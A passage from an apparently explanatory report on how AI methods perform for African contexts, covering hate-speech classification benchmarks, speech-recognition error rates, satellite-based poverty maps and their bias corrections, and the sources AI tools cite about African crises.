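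The evidence in favour of translation comes from other tasks. *IrokoBench* (2024) found that translating test questions into English helped models trained mainly on English, but its tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and logical inference. The benefit may not extend to classifying social media posts, because an insult, unlike a sum, may have no equivalent in English.

Mixing languages makes classification harder still. The tweet with *oloriburuku* begins in English and ends in Yoruba, and people write Moroccan Arabic in both Arabic and Latin letters. Software that identifies languages often fails on such posts, so they may never reach the classifier. The *AfriHate* team built its own language identifier for social media and asked annotators to discard tweets in the wrong language. If these steps also removed some heavily mixed tweets, the test may be easier than classifying posts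 in practice.

### Results by language

Precision, recall and the F1 score work as they do for coded interviews, with hateful posts as the cases to find. With three labels, researchers often calculate an F1 score for each label and take the unweighted average, called macro F1. This gives a rare label such as hate as much weight as a common one.

Muhammad and colleagues tested GPT-4o with instructions only, and then with 20 labelled tweets added to the prompt. They compared it with AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller model already trained on text in all 15 languages, which they fine-tuned on thousands of labelled tweets. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last two columns cover only the hate label and come from one prompt and one training run.

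| Language | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples | Small trained model | Hate only, GPT-4o with examples | Hate only, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 74 | 79 | 63 | 71 | 56 |
| Amharic | 62 | 68 | 75 | 68 | 78 |
| Hausa | 57 | 58 | 82 | 41 | 73 |
| Igbo | 69 | 81 | 90 | 75 | 91 |
| Kinyarwanda | 63 | 75 | 80 | 82 | 79 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 66 | 76 | 81 | 61 | 69 |
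| Nigerian Pidgin | 66 | 65 | 69 | 57 | 49 |
| Oromo | 60 | 72 | 78 | 73 | 80 |
| Somali | 63 | 66 | 72 | 45 | 33 |
| Swahili | 74 | 85 | 91 | 80 | 88 |
| Tigrinya | 46 | 60 | 78 | 64 | 85 |
| Twi | 53 | 76 | 79 | 54 | 60 |
| Xhosa | 59 | 66 | 87 | 38 | 72 |
| Yoruba | 75 | 77 | 74 | 53 | 12 |
| Zulu | 54 | 71 | 87 | 68 | 80 |

The small model had the best overall score in 13 of the 15 languages. It had an advantage because its training tweets came from the same searches and annotators as the test tweets. GPT-4o did better at finding hate in five languages, including Yoruba, for which the dataset contains only 150 hateful tweets. The small model had too few Yoruba examples to learn from, and both models' Yoruba scores are uncertain because there were so few to test on.

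The overall scores may also overstate the models' performance. The paper describes them as macro F1, but for Twi the trained model's scores on the three labels average 64, compared with 79 in the table. The overall scores may give more weight to common labels, or the single run may have been unusually poor.

Most of the benefit of examples came from the first five, which raised GPT-4o's average from 63 to 69. Fifteen more added only three points. Examples help partly because the line between hate and abuse is hard to explain. Ojo and colleagues describe a Yoruba post calling Igbo people brainless. Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it as abuse, apparently because of the insulting word. With five examples, it identified the post as an attack on an ethnic group. The researchers note that native speakers often need examples too.

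### The case for prompting an LLM

Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*. They tested GPT on 12 languages, including African ones, and found that it accurately detected various psychological features in texts, as judged by human annotators. It needed only simple prompts and no additional training data. They argue that LLMs make text analysis accessible to more researchers and could encourage work on understudied languages.

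The two findings are compatible. Rathje and colleagues compared GPT with older methods, including dictionaries, which count words from a fixed list and share the weaknesses of keyword filters. An LLM can outperform a word list and still do worse than a model trained on thousands of local tweets.

The gap between large language models and small trained models also varies by task. In tests by Ojo and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 68 on sentiment in African languages, compared with 72 for a small trained model. On hate speech they scored 64 and 62, compared with 77. A reader can often tell that a tweet is angry without knowing whom it is about, but recognizing hate usually requires knowing the target.

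Small models also depend on labelled data that many languages lack. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) further trained a model on 3.56 million sentences from X (formerly Twitter) and news sites, because the text available for low-resource languages is disproportionately religious. The model's average score rose from 51 to 58 for sentiment and from 65 to 70 for hate speech. But it still scored only about 24 on sentiment in Oromo and Tigrinya, which had no labelled sentiment tweets for training. In such languages an LLM may be the only practical choice, which supports the argument about access.

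### How far newer models have closed the gap

There seems to be no published test of 2026 models on *AfriHate*, so evidence of progress must come from other tasks. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares English with an average of 14 African languages. The report appeared in October 2026, but the models in it are much older.

| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African languages | Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | Gemini 2.0 Flash, African languages |
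|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what a user wants | 88 | 84 | 88 | 83 |
| Identifying the topic of a text | 90 | 85 | 87 | 85 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 89 | 68 | 87 | 67 |
| Mathematics | 82 | 60 | 93 | 68 |
| Average of seven tasks | 81 | 67 | 80 | 67 |

The gap between English and the African languages had nearly closed for simple classification, even in these models. A researcher can therefore expect much better results when sorting Hausa or Zulu posts into health, sport and politics than when looking for hate speech, which requires more inference. Openly available models lagged further behind. Gemma 3 27B, which researchers can run on their own computers, averaged 80 in English and 53 in the African languages.

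Later models have improved unevenly. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested whether LLMs could label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Without examples, GPT-4o labelled 54 per cent of words correctly in Efik, a Nigerian language, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 80 per cent correctly. The figure rose from 76 to 89 per cent in Wolof but only from 63 to 65 in Xhosa, and it did not rise in Hausa. The amount of text online is not always a good guide to performance. Wolof scored higher than Xhosa with both models, although it had the least web text and the lowest score of the 14 African languages in a comparison by Ojo and colleagues.

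On UBC NLP's leaderboard for African languages, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56 overall, GPT-5 scored 50 and GPT-4.1 scored 36. However, GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below the older Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher who updates a model mid-study could therefore get worse results for some languages, and would need to repeat the checks.

### Hate speech in an ordinary day of tweets

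Benchmarks contain a far higher share of hateful posts than a normal feed, because their creators searched for such posts. In *AfriHate*, 45 per cent of the Amharic tweets are hateful. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew random samples from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled an average of only 0.29 per cent as hateful across eight languages. Arabic is the only one of the eight widely spoken in Africa as a first language.

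When hate is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. Suppose a classifier finds 90 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. In 100,000 ordinary tweets, it would find 261 of the 290 hateful ones but also flag 1,994 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 12 per cent. On the Amharic tweets in *AfriHate*, the same error rates would give a precision of 97 per cent.

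Tonneau and colleagues found this problem in practice. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The other classifiers give each tweet a score, so the researchers could measure how well they ranked hateful tweets above the rest. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the best classifier reached 0.31 for French, 0.11 for English and 0.08 for Arabic. It reached 0.05 for tweets from Nigeria and 0.10 for those from Kenya, where English dominates. But it reached 0.07 for the United States and 0.28 for India, so the results do not follow a simple divide between the West and other regions.

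These rankings can still save researchers a lot of work. In a typical language, the top 3.2 per cent of tweets by score contained half of the hateful ones. Local annotators could read that top group, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many hateful tweets the classifier had missed.

### How a classifier creates differences between languages

Errors matter most when researchers compare languages. If 10 per cent of posts in each of two languages are hateful, and a classifier with no false alarms finds 90 per cent of them in one language and 50 per cent in the other, it reports

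first language: 10% × 0.9 = 9%

second language: 10% × 0.5 = 5%.

A study would conclude that hate is nearly twice as common among speakers of the first language. The opposite error is just as possible, because false alarms inflate the count. In general,

reported share = true share × recall / precision.

An F1 score does not show whether a classifier overcounts or undercounts. If 10 per cent of posts belong to a category, a classifier with precision and recall of 0.5 has an F1 score of 0.5 and labels the correct share of posts, 10 per cent, though half of those labels are wrong. A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of one third also has an F1 score of 0.5, but it labels only 3.3 per cent of posts. Researchers who compare languages therefore need precision and recall for each language, measured on posts like those in their study.

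Differences in classifier accuracy can distort comparisons even within one country. The small model trained on *AfriHate* had an F1 score of 91 for hate in Igbo and 12 in Yoruba, both major languages of Nigeria. Anyone who used it to compare hostility among Igbo and Yoruba speakers would mostly be measuring how well the classifier handles each language. GPT-4o's scores of 75 and 53 are closer, but still too far apart for a safe comparison. If local speakers coded a random sample of posts in each language, researchers could apply the same kind of statistical correction as for interviews.

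### Radio and voice notes

Written posts leave out people who take part in public debate mainly by speaking. *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen* (González Senosiain, 2026) reports that a speaker at a summit in Accra called language technology in Ghana a problem of voice, not text, because many potential users speak a local language but do not read it. The speaker said that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, while the speaker's own project had 16 hours.

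Automatic transcription could bring phone-in shows and voice notes into research that now relies on tweets. The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

A transcript of 100 spoken words with 20 wrong, five missing and five added has an error rate of 30 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the software adds many words. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports rates above 100 per cent for every version of Whisper it covers, including 121 per cent for large-v3. Meta's models that had been trained on a little Bambara did much better.

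*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested newer systems on unscripted speech, including podcasts and interviews. The table gives word error rates for some of the languages.

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Meta's Omnilingual, 7B | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 16.5% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| Swahili | 7.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Xhosa | 29.3% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| Zulu | 23.7% | 20.2% | 25.6% |
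| Amharic | 24.9% | 32.7% | 25.3% |
| Hausa | 26.9% | 50.2% | 28.5% |
| Yoruba | 29.6% | 36.1% | 27.1% |
| Igbo | 42.5% | 45.9% | 28.7% |
| Fulani | 72.9% | 55.7% | 35.2% |

Error rates for Swahili and Kinyarwanda are now fairly close to those on standard English tests, which are often below 5 per cent, but Awobade and colleagues suspect that some systems had already been trained on similar recordings in these two languages. They work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2, and they used that system's transcripts to decide which faulty recordings to check and remove. This may have favoured their own system.

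Fine-tuning helps in most languages. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people talking freely about pictures in 19 African languages. The best model covering all 19 had an average error rate of 52.3 per cent without fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned model had 31.5 per cent. The rate fell from 32 to 11 per cent in Luganda and from 85 to 37 per cent in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language. But the rate for Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana, was still 69 per cent, and in Lingala fine-tuning did not improve on the best existing model.

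Training on more recordings does not always make speech recognition much more accurate. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Whisper's error rate in Kinyarwanda fell from 100 to 32 per cent as researchers fine-tuned it on more audio, but some languages showed little improvement even with 100 hours of audio.

Transcription errors add to the classifier's own errors. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90 per cent of hateful remarks when the crucial word is correct and none when it is wrong. If transcription software gets that word wrong 7 per cent of the time in Swahili and 27 per cent in Hausa, the classifier will recognize 84 per cent of hateful remarks in Swahili and 66 per cent in Hausa. If 10 per cent of remarks in each language are hateful and there are no false alarms, a study would report rates of 8.4 per cent for Swahili and 6.6 per cent for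 Hausa.

This is only a rough guide, because the surrounding words may still reveal the hostility, but slang and names may be harder to transcribe than ordinary words. A transcript also loses the tone of voice that can distinguish a joke from a threat. There seems to be no published test of a hate speech classifier on transcribed African radio, so researchers would have to ask local speakers to label the original audio and compare their labels with the classifier's.

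## Mapping poverty from satellite images

Satellites photograph every village, including those whose people write nothing online, so a poverty map made from satellite images doesn't depend on how much text a country has produced. But the images show roofs, roads and fields rather than incomes, and the resulting errors tend to affect the same kinds of places in many countries.

Researchers turned to satellites because surveys are scarce. *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) found that 39 of the 59 African countries in World Bank data had conducted fewer than two national surveys of household consumption between 2000 and 2010, including 14 that had conducted none. Many poorer countries rely on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which record what households own. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts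 the cost of running one annually at $1.5 million to $2 million per country.

### From images to a wealth score

The ground truth comes from survey clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Interviewers visit 20 to 30 households per cluster and ask, for example, whether they have a television or a flush toilet. Researchers turn each household's answers into a wealth score, average the scores for the cluster and pair the average with a satellite image of the area. A model learns which image features go with high scores, then estimates scores for places nobody has surveyed.

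A single survey may cover only a few hundred clusters, far too few to train a large image network from scratch. Jean and colleagues therefore started with a network that had already learned to detect edges and corners from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They then trained it to predict from a daytime satellite image how brightly a place is lit at night, which is a rough sign of economic activity and is known for the whole world. They used the surveys only in the last step, to fit a regression that predicts wealth from the network's image features.

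The researchers tested the method in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda. It explained 55 to 75 per cent of the variation in asset wealth between clusters, and 37 to 55 per cent of the variation in consumption in the four countries with suitable data. This share, called R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average for every place.

The method's advantage over night lights was smallest among the very poor. It explained 12 percentage points more of the variation in consumption than night lights alone for clusters below three times the international poverty line, but only four points more for clusters below the line itself.

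Accuracy is still in a similar range. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) lists R² values from 0.56 to 0.76 in eight recent papers and reports 0.75 for its own model, which covers 38 African countries. The studies use different data and tests, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to progress.

Newer models are better at tracking changes in wealth. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempov, a model trained on three million pairs of satellite images before it was given any wealth data. When then trained on full census data, it explained 69 per cent of the variation in changes in wealth across Malawi over a decade, and 46 per cent in Mozambique. With only 5 per cent of the earlier census, these figures fell to 31 and 29 per cent.

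An R² of 0.75 still allows large errors for individual places. For each neighbourhood, Pettersson and colleagues calculated a range that should contain the true score 90 per cent of the time. The typical range was 28.7 points wide on a scale from 0 to 100. A range that wide around the average score would run from households with basic floors and few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

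### Accuracy within towns and within the countryside

A map can also score well nationally by separating towns from the countryside, since towns are usually richer. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested how much accuracy remains when towns are compared only with towns, and villages only with villages. They used data from Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country they trained a model on three-quarters of the places and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits.

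Accuracy here is the rank correlation between the map and the survey, which is 1 if both put places in exactly the same order of wealth. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone, and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country, it was substantially lower among urban places, rural places, or both than for the country as a whole. Accuracy was lower in urban areas in seven countries and lower in rural areas in Colombia, Peru and the United States.

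Aiken and colleagues also trained a model to predict only whether a place was urban, and checked how well its predictions ranked places by wealth. The table gives the results, along with the rural share of places that would receive aid in a simulation described below.

| Country | Rank correlation, wealth map | Rank correlation, urban prediction only | Rural share of aid, using survey | Rural share of aid, using map |
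|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 | 90.3% | 93.6% |
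| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 | 50.0% | 52.1% |

In Honduras and Indonesia, predicting whether a place is urban works almost as well as predicting its wealth. Predicting whether a place is urban works badly in India and the United States, so the wealth maps there must rely on other visible differences.

Western training data cannot explain the gaps in this study, because Aiken and colleagues took their image features from a network with random weights, untrained on any photographs, and fitted each model to the country's own survey. The United States had the lowest national rank correlation of the ten countries, though the comparison is loose because the US data measure income across large areas rather than assets in villages. A model pretrained on ImageNet could still inherit a bias from those photographs, but none of these studies measures how much that matters.

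Most of the inequality that these maps can miss is within countries. Zheng and colleagues estimate that differences within countries account for about 80 per cent of wealth inequality across Africa. They calculated this from Tempov's map, so their estimate is subject to the map's errors.

### Who would receive aid

Satellite maps have helped to target social assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. To see how errors in the maps could affect such programmes, Aiken and colleagues simulated one that aimed to give aid to the poorest fifth of places in each country. The maps correctly identified 54 to 71 per cent of these places, depending on the country. Because the programme had a fixed number of slots, a less poor place received aid instead of each one missed. When the programme was limited to rural areas, the maps identified 38 to 73 per cent of the poorest fifth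 there. When it was limited to urban areas, they identified 46 to 65 per cent.

In eight countries, using the map instead of the survey moved aid from rural to urban places. The largest shift was in Peru, where about 92 of every 100 places selected using the map were rural, compared with 97 using the survey. In the Philippines and the United States, aid moved from urban to rural places, which suggests that the map missed poor urban areas because they looked like richer ones.

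These shifts are small compared with the 29 to 46 per cent of eligible places that the maps missed. In Honduras, nearly all the places that either method selected were rural, so most mistakes there must have replaced one rural place with another. A programme could therefore divide its money fairly between urban and rural areas and still miss many of the poorest villages.

Aiken and colleagues propose two causes that work in opposite directions. Predictions are pulled towards the average, which makes rural areas look too rich, and they rely on visible urban development, which makes poor city districts look too rich. They tested this by checking whether aid was more skewed in simulations where each cause seemed stronger. The expected link was noticeable for the first cause in Kenya (correlation −.31) and for the second in the United States (.47), but it was weak or absent in most other cases.

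The researchers then tried two remedies. The first adjusts the predictions so that the urban and rural averages match those in the survey. This often brought the allocation closer to the survey's, but could make it worse in the Philippines and the United States, and in Mexico it sent too much aid to rural areas. The second sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural places, based on how many of each the survey found to be poor. This worked in all ten countries. But both remedies require a reliable record of which places are urban, and when the researchers predicted urban status from satellite images too, most of the benefit disappeared.

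Later studies have found similar weaknesses. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), which covers Sri Lanka, reports a rank correlation of 0.756 in rural areas and 0.516 in urban ones. All 1,925 of the small areas below the study's poverty threshold were rural, so a model trained on the study's poverty index has no examples of urban poverty to learn from, even if poor people live in Sri Lankan cities. Adding phone records and more image features helped one type of model find 55 per cent of the 100 poorest small areas, up from 44 per cent.

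Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2025) found in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Machine Learning-Based Poverty Mapping* that models applied to unsurveyed parts of East Africa overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in richer, urban ones. Methods that account for location improved accuracy overall but helped little where the models were weakest. The researchers call for more representative training data, especially from poor and rural regions. Unequal data therefore contributes to these errors, but the shortage they describe is in local surveys.

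Some maps may also look more accurate than they are because of how researchers test them. In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia found that a common validation procedure can be misleading. With good data, machine learning could match traditional poverty mapping. A version limited to public geographic data did poorly when compared with true poverty rates, and was no better than traditional methods at targeting aid.

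### Why the poorest places look richer than they are

Wealth maps made from satellite images understate the differences between places, much as LLMs understated differences in life satisfaction between countries. This is partly because the model gives a single best guess for each place, and guessing this way also narrowed the spread that LLMs predicted between individuals. Villages that look alike from above get roughly the same score, which is too high for the poorest of them and too low for the richest.

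Noise in the input adds to the problem. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) shows that, in a simple regression, input errors one-third as large as the true variation weaken the estimated relationship by 10 per cent, and errors as large as the true variation weaken it by half. Poverty maps probably have some noise of this kind, because the DHS protects privacy by shifting the published location of a cluster by up to two kilometres in urban areas and usually up to five in rural ones. The satellite image may therefore be centred on the wrong place.

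Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe the pull towards the average with a simple formula:

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m.

In the African data, k averaged 0.79. If the average score is 30, m is 6.3, so a village with a true score of 10 gets a prediction of 14.2 (0.79 × 10 + 6.3), and a neighbourhood with a true score of 70 gets 61.6.

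The pull towards the average in satellite predictions distorts studies that use them to measure whether a project worked. If the predictions show only 79% of true differences in wealth (a k of 0.79), a project that raises wealth by 10 points will appear to raise it by 7.9. *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (2025), for example, uses satellite estimates of wealth in 9,899 African locations as its outcome. Without a correction, both funders' projects would look less effective than they were. If k were the same for both, the study could still show which had the larger effect.

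### Corrections for studies that use the maps

The simplest correction reverses the formula. The map's creators estimate k and m from surveyed places that they kept out of training, then calculate

corrected wealth = (predicted wealth − m) / k.

For the village above, this gives (14.2 − 6.3) / 0.79 = 10. Other researchers can then use the corrected map without collecting new survey data.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud compared this linear correction with three alternatives. The first, based on Tweedie's formula, also adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. The second, proposed by Ratledge and colleagues in 2022, changes the model's training to penalize large errors in any fifth of the wealth distribution. The third is prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for interviews, which requires new survey data. The table shows results from a simulation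 in which the researchers knew the true effects.

| Method | Estimated effect per point of true effect | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Changed training | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% new data | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear correction | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The improvement was smaller with real data. The researchers compared places with and without aid projects, first using surveyed wealth and then predicted wealth. Without a correction, the predicted differences were off by an average of 0.69 points. Tweedie's correction reduced this error to 0.57, while prediction-powered inference with 10 per cent new data raised it to 0.73. With more new data, prediction-powered inference did best.

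The success of Tweedie's correction is hard to explain from the published formula. The formula's adjustments for how common a prediction is should cancel out across a group, which leaves only the division by k to restore the difference between groups. But the researchers set k to 1 in their tests, so dividing by it had no effect. Until someone explains or repeats the result, the linear correction seems safer.

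That correction still assumes that k is the same in the places studied as in those used to estimate it, and that the map's other errors are unrelated to the project. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) addresses cases where the second assumption fails, such as a map that overestimates forest cover far from roads and underestimates it near them. A poverty map could have the same problem if a project installed street lights and the extra light raised the model's estimates of household wealth.

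*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) extends correction with real measurements to cases where some places were more likely to be sampled than others. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) covers studies that use a prediction as an explanatory variable, such as tests of whether poverty leads to conflict.

The linear correction also can't improve the choice of villages for aid. It changes every score by the same rule, so the villages stay in the same order and the poorest fifth on the map remains the same.

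### Countries without a recent survey

Despite their errors, the maps may be better than the alternatives where survey data are old or missing. A commentary on *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* notes that Angola went 44 years between censuses, during which its population grew from 5.6 million to 24.3 million. The data shortage may get worse. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud consider new DHS data unlikely after funding cuts at USAID, the American aid agency that paid for the surveys.

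Even a ten-year-old census can be a poor guide to current wealth. Zheng and colleagues found that wealth in Malawi's 2008 census predicted wealth in 2018 with an R² of 0.42. In Mozambique, the R² for predicting 2017 wealth from the 2007 census was −0.71, which is worse than assigning every place the average. Tempov, a model that predicts wealth from satellite images, still predicted current wealth fairly well when the researchers trained it on an old census and gave it new images. In another test in Malawi, Tempov with 144 surveyed places did about as well as rival models with ten times as many.

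Models can also work in countries they were not trained on. Jean and colleagues found that a model trained in one of their five countries was often nearly as accurate in another. Tempov's predictions for African countries left out of its training had a squared correlation with surveyed wealth above 0.65, but its estimates of the overall level of wealth were less reliable. A map of such predictions could help a government decide which districts to visit first, but it would be risky to use it to estimate how many people are poor.

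Some researchers have made maps without any survey data. *A human-machine collaborative approach measures economic development using satellite imagery* describes a model trained on people's rankings of how developed places looked in satellite images. The researchers applied it to North Korea, where data are hard to obtain, and to five of Asia's least developed countries. The model could reveal new construction around Pyongyang, but a building's appearance is weak evidence of whether the people inside have enough to eat.

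Where a small survey is possible, a map may be most useful for deciding where to send interviewers. Pettersson and colleagues set a poverty line at 20 on their wealth scale and found that their model's predictions wrongly placed 20 per cent of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13 per cent of the others below it. They then developed a method that caps both error rates at 5 per cent by leaving uncertain cases undecided. It classified 69 per cent of neighbourhoods and left the other 31 per cent for follow-up.

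They extended this method to deciding which neighbourhoods get aid. Neighbourhoods almost certainly above the line get nothing, those very likely below it get money without being surveyed, and interviewers survey the rest. In simulations for 17 African countries, this delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood on average than surveying every neighbourhood or giving money to all of them. The model had not been trained on the country being tested, but the method still needed a small local survey to set the error limits.

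Those limits apply to the eligible population as a whole, so the method could leave out 5 per cent of eligible neighbourhoods overall but a much larger share of those in cities. Pettersson and colleagues suggest setting separate limits for such groups, which would require enough survey data from each.

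## Whose publications AI tools cite about Africa

For an August 2026 article in African Arguments, *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible*, Hezron Ochiel asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity humanitarian questions about ten African countries, on topics such as conflict, displacement, food insecurity and health emergencies. Of the 1,083 verifiable citations in the answers, 60 (5.5 per cent) were to organizations based in the country under discussion, while 68.8 per cent were to United Nations agencies and other multilateral bodies.

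The classification depends on where the publishing organization is based, so it is a poor guide to who did the research. A UNICEF report written by Congolese staff in Kinshasa would count as multilateral, and a Kenyan university's study of Somalia would not count as local. The article doesn't break down the remaining quarter of citations. The top ten organizations supplied 58.8 per cent of all citations, with UNICEF first and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, second.

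Kenya accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations. If each country had about a tenth of all citations, nearly 30 per cent of Kenya's were local, compared with about 3 per cent for the other nine countries together. Nigeria also had relatively many local citations. Somalia had one, Sudan had none, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had none out of 100.

Language may explain part of this. Ochiel asked every question in English, which suits sources from Kenya and Nigeria better than those from Congo, where organizations tend to publish in French. Kenya's figure may also partly reflect the many humanitarian organizations that have regional offices in Nairobi.

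ChatGPT is the only tool with separate results, because the other tools did not always show their sources. Across 90 questions, 7.2 per cent of ChatGPT's citations were local and 70.9 per cent were multilateral. The local share for the other three tools must therefore have averaged below 5.5 per cent, although the missing citations could change that.

### What share would be fair

A low local share is a fault only if the tools passed over good local sources. One way to express this is

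representation ratio = local share of citations / local share of suitable sources.

Ochiel acknowledges that the study can't show how many suitable local sources existed, so nobody can calculate the real ratio of local organizations' citation share to their share of suitable reports. A citation share of 5.5 per cent would give a ratio of 0.92, which is close to proportionate, if local organizations produced 6 per cent of the suitable reports, but only 0.18 if they produced 30 per cent.

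The right share of local citations also depends on the question. UNHCR and the International Organization for Migration count displaced people in many countries and publish the results regularly, so they are probably good sources for refugee numbers. A Sudanese newspaper or doctors' association may know sooner which hospitals have closed. Ochiel wants strong local evidence to have a reasonable chance of appearing, rather than a quota for local citations.

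Some local knowledge also appears in AI tools' answers without a citation, because international agencies use local data in their own reports. Ochiel suggests that the agencies link clearly to the local sources. These links would help a researcher find the original data even if the AI tool cited only a UN report.

Academic publishing has its own imbalance. *Knowledge production under hegemonic shadows* (İzgi, Karadag and colleagues, 2026) studied the journal *Africa Spectrum* from 2009 to 2023 and found limited representation of Africa-centred perspectives. An AI tool that cited the literature in exact proportion would reproduce that imbalance.

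### References from memory

An AI tool can search for a source or use what its model learned in training. Without a search, the model predicts an author, title and year as it would any other text. A paper with thousands of citations appears many times in the training text, while a report from a university in Maputo may appear once or never, so the model will tend to name the famous paper. If it hasn't learned a suitable source, it may make up a reference.

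The same problem affects other kinds of knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on rarely mentioned facts, describes a test in which models ranked US holidays accurately but did much worse on cultural events in regions with less online presence, including sub-Saharan Africa.

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, measured the preference for highly cited papers. They took 166 machine-learning papers, hid the references cited in their introductions, and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. About 64 per cent of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. They found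 similar results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) extended this to other disciplines in a larger experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. GPT-4o produced about 275,000 references, of which 43 per cent matched a publication in the researchers' database. About 90 per cent of these matches were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and over 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, more than twice the share among the papers' actual references.

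The experiment could have missed some regional work, because a real article in a journal the database doesn't cover would count as invented. The 10,000 papers also came only from journals in the top quarter of their field's rankings, so the experiment gives little evidence of what GPT-4o would suggest to someone writing for a small journal in Dakar.

Newer models also tend to cite papers that are already highly cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models in four fields where a typical paper has 50 to 100 citations. The median citation count of the real papers each model cited ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano. This tendency was generally strongest in the models that invented the fewest references, so a tool can become more reliable while citing a narrower set of work.

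None of these experiments measured where the cited authors worked, but a preference for highly cited work could still disadvantage African research. According to *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025), bibliometric databases concentrate on English-language publications and on the Global North, so their citation counts mostly reflect the interests of researchers there. A study that changed how Malawi treats malaria might have few citations in such a database. A model that prefers highly cited work would then be less likely to cite the study, even if the model had no preference between countries.

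### Fame and geography

Studies of whom LLMs name as experts come closer to measuring geography. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six openly available models without web access to recommend physicists, such as the five most influential, those active in the 1950s or those early in their careers. They repeated each request three times a day for a month and compared the names with the American Physical Society's publication records.

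Researchers based in the United States made up about 30 per cent of the physicists in those records but more than half of the recommendations in every task. The models also favoured people with many publications and citations. One model, Gemma 2 9B, included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations.

Fame could account for much of the American advantage. If Americans made up 30 per cent of all physicists but 50 per cent of the most cited tenth, a model that chose only from that tenth, without regard to country, would name Americans half the time. Researchers would have to compare American and Indian physicists with similar citation records to find a separate geographical bias. Barolo and colleagues report fame and country separately but did not make this comparison.

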